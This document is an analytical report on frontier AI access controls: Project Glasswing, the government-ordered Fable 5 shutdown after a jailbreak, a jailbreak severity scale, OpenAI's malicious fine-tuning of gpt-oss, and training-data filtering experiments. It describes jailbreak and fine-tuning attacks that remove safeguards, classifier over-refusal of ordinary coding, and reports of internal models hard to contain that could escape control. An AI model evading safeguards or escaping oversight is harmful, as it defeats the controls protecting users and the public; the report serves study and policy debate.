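Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that finders usually give maintainers to fix a flaw before publishing it, and Anthropic was probably missing fixes that maintainers had released without an announcement.

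Better AI had already made the maintainers' work harder. They could quickly dismiss the nonsense reports that earlier models produced, but they have to investigate plausible ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said before the launch that he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good.

Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, passes on figures showing that by 22 May open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, of all severities. The weaker model led to more known patches because its users didn't have to wait for volunteer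 maintainers.

A stronger model still helps a team that can act on its findings. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

### The backlog in November

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. These figures include the work of other Claude models. In May, the figures were 97 patches for 1,596 reports. The share of flaws with a known patch had thus doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

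The 90-day period no longer explains the oldest cases. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, they would cover less than 40 percent of those reports after more than five months. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. A patch also protects only the users who install it, as the Heartbleed figures showed.

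Checking was also slow, and outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the 37,966 suspected flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as still "bottlenecked" on people to validate findings. Projects that opt in to the new service, OSS Scanner, receive reports that no person has reviewed. Their maintainers hear about flaws sooner but have to check the reports themselves.

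Stenberg's experience suggests how much work that can be. On 6 November he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed. Curl is only one project, so its results may not be typical. The firms' figure is also generous, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

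The harshest assessment came from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September, while Anthropic counted 629. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the totals differ because VulnCheck counted only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic also counted patches from maintainers who never answered its report. VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low, since it found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

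Attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and VulnCheck took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but attackers would also leave a flaw alone if most users had already installed the patch or if there were easier ways in.

### What the partners did with the time

Anthropic's dashboard omits most of the partners' repairs, because a company such as Microsoft can fix its own products without reporting the flaw to anyone. In an Anthropic survey, some of the partners reported finding at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic thought the full effect was at least five times larger. Outsiders can't check either figure, and both concern discoveries rather than repairs.

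The CVE list provides better evidence. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product when a fix is ready, so this suggests many of them used the time. Some of the increase probably came from other AI models, which were improving too.

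Early access did not protect every partner's customers. Palo Alto Networks was one of the eleven launch partners, and by May one of its releases contained more than five times the usual number of patches. In October, attackers still broke into some of its firewalls through PHP2Shell and a flaw in Linux, because the company builds PHP and Linux into its product but controls neither.

When it announced a broader cybersecurity effort on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

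### Who got in

All eleven launch partners were American. Anthropic chose the June group mainly for the damage that an attack on their software could do. For most of them, an attack could harm more than 100 million people. The group came from over 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Even so, most countries had no organisation in the programme.

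There is a good argument for starting with large suppliers. When Microsoft repairs Windows, the fix can protect a clinic in a country Anthropic has never considered. But Microsoft can't repair a program the clinic commissioned or a server its staff set up badly. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

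Small open-source projects mostly received reports about their code instead of access to the model. OSS Scanner accepts only established projects that are important to security, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for those that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. XZ Utils would surely have been important enough in 2021, but its one exhausted volunteer could not have kept up. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits to help secure open-source software. Projects can use the credits to draft patches, but not to pay maintainers to review them.

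Access also has commercial value. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access gave them an advantage over competitors that had to wait.

The Stanford researchers who examined GPT-2's release recommended that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such large projects. By October, Anthropic was vetting members of the least restricted tier together with the US government. This limits Anthropic's control over who gets access, but a power company in India or Brazil is unlikely to consider the US government neutral.

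Every new member adds employees and passwords that an attacker can target. Anthropic therefore requires organisations to meet security standards before they join. A stolen password does less lasting damage than stolen weights, since Anthropic can block the account, but the thief might first use the model to build exploits or copy a list of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's dashboard shows the number of flaws but not the number of misused accounts, so the public can't use it to tell whether outsiders have gained access.

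Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic hash of each flaw in its own ledger until the disclosure period ends. The hash is a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the flaw but lets people check later that Anthropic hasn't changed its description.

Since August, some customers have had access to the benefits of Mythos 5 without instructing it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model on a fixed task and return only the result, such as a patch or a security alert. Customers can't directly ask these tools for an exploit. Claude Security also returns descriptions of the flaws it finds, which would help an attacker who scanned someone else's program. Anthropic intends it for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a private repository.

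### Are open models available anyhow?

In July, Huang objected that withholding Mythos achieved little because comparable open models already existed. His company, Nvidia, had been a Glasswing partner since April.

He was partly right about finding flaws. Anthropic had acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated ones. But in CAISI's test of exploiting browser flaws, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had got less than half as far as Mythos Preview. So in July, Anthropic was still withholding an ability that criminals could not get by downloading a model.

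By September a newer Chinese open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits. This was a little sooner than Anthropic had expected, since it predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. Anthropic's case for Glasswing always assumed that others would catch up, so this doesn't show that the head start was useless, but it does weaken the case for continuing to restrict Mythos Preview. A stronger successor would need a new comparison with the open models available at the time.

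I think the slow repairs are a more serious problem for Glasswing than Huang's objection. If a project's unrepaired flaws pile up during the months gained, its users benefit little, because an attacker may find the same flaws with the next capable model. But slow repairs are also a reason to give defenders more time. A maintainer who needs two weeks to fix each serious flaw can fix about ten in five months, and can't start on a flaw until someone reports it.

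### Mythos 5.2 and the models kept inside

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a parallel scheme that gave vetted security teams fewer restrictions on its other models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. The first is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and eligible individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply. The second adds authorised mock attacks and admits only organisations. The third, which has the fewest restrictions, is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and transfers between banks. Existing Glasswing members moved to this third tier.

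Anthropic continued this approach on 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

Glasswing began as a temporary head start, but vetted access is now a regular part of how Anthropic sells its models. Everyone eventually got the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI's partners had tested, but under Anthropic's system the public may keep getting a guarded version while approved customers get more. OpenAI had already adopted a similar arrangement, giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. Axios pointed out in June that selective access also lets the companies earn money from abilities they won't sell to everyone.

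Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that even this is cautious enough. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

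Keeping a model inside the company would stop customers from misusing it, but the model could still escape the company's control, and spies could still steal the weights. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

A company that released nothing could also keep using its best model to build the next one. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so the company's models could quickly get further ahead of those outsiders can test. Invited auditors would then matter more, because nobody else could examine the newest model, even through an ordinary account.

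Defenders could still benefit somewhat from an internal model if its developer used it to search their software for vulnerabilities and sent them the results, as Anthropic already does for open-source projects. Maintainers would then receive more reports, but they would have to write the patches with weaker models.

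## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026: a closed model withdrawn and repaired

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide three days after releasing it to the public, in response to an order from the US government. Less than three weeks later, it restored the model with a new safeguard that applied to every user at once. Anthropic could do both because it had never published the weights.

### From release to return

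Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders, had fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

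The next day, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

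Access came back in stages. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have prevented the order. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the company had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade the company. Anthropic's side said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand without hearing an objection, and that Friday's demand came with no details of the threat.

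Anthropic and the US government were already in a legal fight. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some observers therefore suspected the order was a punishment.

### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a better classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier blocks over 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and the request goes to Opus 4.8 as before. Customers had nothing to install, unlike the server owners who had to fix Heartbleed themselves.

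A safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time would not by itself stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use to catch people who keep trying. To do this, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a condition that a hospital running a downloaded model doesn't have to accept.

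The figure comes from Anthropic itself and covers a single technique. The company thinks no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive. By the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But if the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why the department had to act within hours.

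The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests, and it flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, because an attacker may disguise a dangerous request as one of them. A wider safety margin stops more attackers but also interrupts more programmers. Fable 5 already had a wider margin than earlier models before the new classifier was added.

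CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, expected this to make defensive work with Fable 5 harder. Fable 5 had sometimes refused questions about drug patents from a writer at the law firm Steptoe, who found it "even touchier than before" after its return. That is one person's impression, and drug patents have little to do with a cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's announcement gives a percentage for the attacks the classifier blocks but none for the extra refusals, so customers can't tell how much usefulness they lost.

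Central repair also imposes the same compromise on all customers. A company that hosts an open-weight model can set a wide safety margin for anonymous users and a narrow one for its own security team. Fable 5's customers had to accept Anthropic's choice or apply for a less guarded model.

### A marginal-risk defence of a closed model

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had given nobody a new ability. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

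This is marginal-risk reasoning, which people more often use to defend publishing weights. Huang used it against Anthropic three weeks after Fable 5's return, when he objected to withholding Mythos. If the argument applies to Fable 5, it also applies to an open-weight model whose abilities add nothing to what people can already download.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important model in the comparison. Anthropic could have strengthened the safeguards on its older models, and OpenAI could have done the same for GPT-5.5, but neither company could have withdrawn Kimi. The foreigners the order shut out of Fable 5 could have run Kimi, a Chinese model, on their own machines and got the same results.

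Some outsiders supported Anthropic's view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Still, Anthropic chose the comparison, and five of the eight models were its own. Anthropic's account also changed a little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code.

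The government seems to have been assessing a different risk from Anthropic. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the danger is what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely, and any jailbreak is a warning that they might. Anthropic was measuring only what this jailbreak had let through. Both approaches are reasonable, but Amazon's report could settle only Anthropic's question. The government's question depended on whether a more determined user could have bypassed more of the safeguards, and the best evidence on that was that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

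### Four criteria for the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. The first two of its four criteria concern what the attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

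| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of that gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

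The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak it described would probably have scored zero, no matter how easy it was to find and use.

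Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for a known software flaw, since defenders have the scanners too, but it makes less sense when the baseline moves because another dangerous model has been released. Once an open-weight model can write a certain kind of exploit, a jailbreak that gets the same exploit from a closed model scores lower, though the exploit does as much damage as before. The scoring rule therefore has the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues described.

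One reason to raise a score is that no fix is available in the near term. Assessors who applied the scale to open-weight models would always have a reason to raise the score, since no fix is sure to reach every copy.

### What customers lost

Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, which had been its strongest public model a week earlier. For people who asked Claude questions, the shutdown mostly meant going back to the previous version.

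Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more to do. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to search for every tool that called the model, including tools that updated to the newest version automatically. It also warned that switching to another model might require fresh checks against promises to customers, data rules or industry regulations. A bank that has approved one model for a task therefore can't always replace it immediately.

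Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes software for drafting court documents, sued the government on 23 June. Its complaint called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that the company said every further day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the shutdown, so Legion had presumably run its business on something else before that. But Legion also employed Canadian developers in Canada, who could not have used Fable 5 without a licence even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality.

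The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers, but it also took Mythos 5 from the vetted defenders who were using it to find and repair flaws. American organisations on the approved list waited two weeks to get it back, and other members of Project Glasswing waited longer.

Customers had little protection in their contracts. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages for which suppliers usually give credits and the long ones that let a customer cancel. The firm recommends that customers require suppliers to show that they can switch to a substitute model.

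Most customers' fallback was another Anthropic model, which protects them if one model is withdrawn but not if an order covers the whole company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, found that many more American businesses were talking about open models after the shutdown, and that the desire for alternatives was especially strong in Europe. However, the most capable open models were Chinese, and companies feared that the US government might ban those too.

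### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the practical effect a "global kill switch". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

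The order was a poor match for the danger because it restricted access by nationality rather than intent. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using the unrepaired model, while a Canadian lawyer could not. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

The legal basis for the restriction was also doubtful. Users of Fable 5 never receive its weights, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Lutnick's letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered every foreigner.

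The department might answer that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because remote users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, however, thought the legal basis was at least plausible. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

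Few people were involved in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why the same order could not recall published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter could have forced the company to stop offering the files and shut down its own service. Copies that others had already downloaded would have remained on their machines. American hosting companies might have complied with similar letters, but a laboratory in India with its own copy and enough processors could have kept using the model.

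The law would probably also have been an obstacle. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, since weights are the technology itself. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the export rules exempt software that has already been widely distributed. If courts apply that exemption to weights, the government would lose most of its legal power over them once they are published.

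On availability, this favors open release. If Legion's developers had been able to download Fable 5, they could have kept using it despite any dispute between Anthropic and the White House, provided they could afford to run it. A customer who used the open model through a hosting company would have had less secure access, because the host could have switched it off, though the customer might have found another host.

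The shutdown counts against open release on containment. If Fable 5's weights had been public, anyone who knew the jailbreak could have kept using it on a private copy. Most attackers wouldn't have needed the jailbreak, because they could have removed the safeguards.

The value of being able to contain Fable 5 in June depends on who was right about the jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, customers lost access to the model and the shutdown prevented almost no harm. If the jailbreak gave novices the full hacking ability of Mythos, the company's ability to close the flaw for everyone in one evening would have prevented a great deal of harm. A closed model can be shut down in either case, and the people who ordered the June shutdown published neither their evidence nor their criteria.

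### The executive order and the question of licensing

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

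Developers of such models could then join a voluntary framework. They would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government. The government would therefore get access before even a restricted release such as Glasswing. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

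Adam Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had given his reasons in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but several together do. The government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a broad launch. OpenAI had technically volunteered to limit the release, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic.

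Critics on the right reached the same conclusion as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the Fable directive the very preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. One official gave this view some support by telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

The word "licensing" is generous in one respect, because a licensing system normally has published standards, a way to apply and a right of appeal. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls in return for three promises: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, but did not specify which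 circumstances. The framework that followed in August was not public when Conner wrote in October.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model. Days before the shutdown, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models on the basis of an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wanted Congress to set standards and a process.

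Such a law would have to account for the difference between open and closed developers. In practice the government can demand a repair from a closed developer at any time, and it has said that its August framework does not restrict open models after release. A developer that wanted to avoid another letter like Lutnick's would have a reason to publish its weights before anyone had finished testing them.

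## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: safeguards built in before the weights go out

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 after release because it controlled every copy. A developer that publishes weights has to do its safety work before release, and it can't rely on the refusals it trains into the model, since users can easily remove them. It can test how dangerous the model would become if an attacker retrained it, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous things. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, but the model was still very good at hacking.

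### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated misuse risk by counting how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. OpenAI therefore trained a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning.

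The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities.

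For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions. It also had its closed model o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, it used 264 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. gpt-oss could browse the web here too, so OpenAI blocked websites that gave away the solutions.

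The biology training had a large effect, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

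The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, which required chaining several steps together, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so the testers gained nothing by removing refusals. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too early.

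Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles. An attacker could make that many when searching open-source code on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

### From test results to a decision

Under OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall. Other open-weight models were nearly as capable in biology.

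Wallace and colleagues write that these results "contributed to" the decision to publish, but they don't give a formal rule or say what result would have stopped the release. Their reasoning implies that the most dangerous version the testers can make must both stay below High and add little to what people can already download. The first condition guards against the "boiling frog" problem they acknowledge.

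Tse and colleagues propose a more explicit rule. A developer would publish the weights only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously fine-tuned versions. It would restrict or stage the release if the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, and suspend it if the model crosses a red line. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable, but a bad result would limit or suspend the release.

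Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which they did not fine-tune, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make those three models. This error is on the cautious side because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with that of o3, a closed model, so the comparison can't show whether gpt-oss gave attackers more than they could already download. Later results from CAISI suggest that it may have. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on real web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 36.0. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and R1-0528 scored 35.5. Both were well behind the closed GPT-5, which scored 65.6 on CVE-Bench and 73.5 on Cybench, so the release was probably still defensible. But the evidence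 for low marginal risk was stronger in biology than in hacking.

### What a later attacker could do

A worst-case test shows how dangerous the testers managed to make a model, but someone with better methods may make it more dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

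Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They ran the model with simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several AI agents. An attacker might also restore biological knowledge by training the model on the kind of documents OpenAI had filtered out.

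According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a huge body of text. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained without any restriction on hacking material solved 90.5 percent. K3's weights had been public since July, so an attacker with Moonshot's methods and computing power could have started from the same weights. A test that used only modest fine-tuning could easily have failed to reveal how good at hacking K3 could become within three months.

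Few attackers have those methods or that much computing power, and the training may have cost far more than the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker. But a government could probably afford it, and published weights remain available as training gets cheaper.

The Kimi figures also make OpenAI's hacking result less reassuring. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it used its time poorly and stopped too early, better general training might improve its hacking without any further training on hacking itself.

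Outsiders can retest gpt-oss, but they can't repeat OpenAI's experiment exactly because the company published only an outline of its methods and did not release the maliciously fine-tuned weights. Withholding these was sensible, but it means the public has to trust OpenAI's account of how hard its testers tried. If a retest revealed a serious danger, the finding could inform the next release, but OpenAI couldn't recall the copies already downloaded. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month.

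Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Tse and colleagues now call it a necessary step.

### Training a model to be ignorant of biology

A worst-case test can stop a dangerous release but doesn't make the model safer. OpenAI also tried to limit the hazardous knowledge in gpt-oss by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, especially in biology, and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data seems to have had little effect. One likely reason is that the same fact usually appears in many documents, so a model can still learn it from the remaining half.

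A more thorough filter worked much better in a controlled experiment published the same month. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design and amount of training, but the researchers filtered documents related to biological threats out of some models' training data.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. It removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage, including many harmless ones. Another version of the filter used a small classifier to check suspicious documents from the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

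O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, which are a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that didn't show them the options side by side. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

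The team then attacked the filtered models and compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Fine-tuning on biology text, up to 10,000 steps | Largely held | Failed much sooner |
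| Supplying the missing facts in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the facts | Failed | Failed |

The longest fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens of biology text and took only about 17 hours on two processors. Anyone who can run its 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training data would be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used an existing collection of biology papers, which had cost its creators more than $200,000, including the tests that came with it. Collecting data on real weapons would require rarer expertise.

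### When the prompt contains the missing facts

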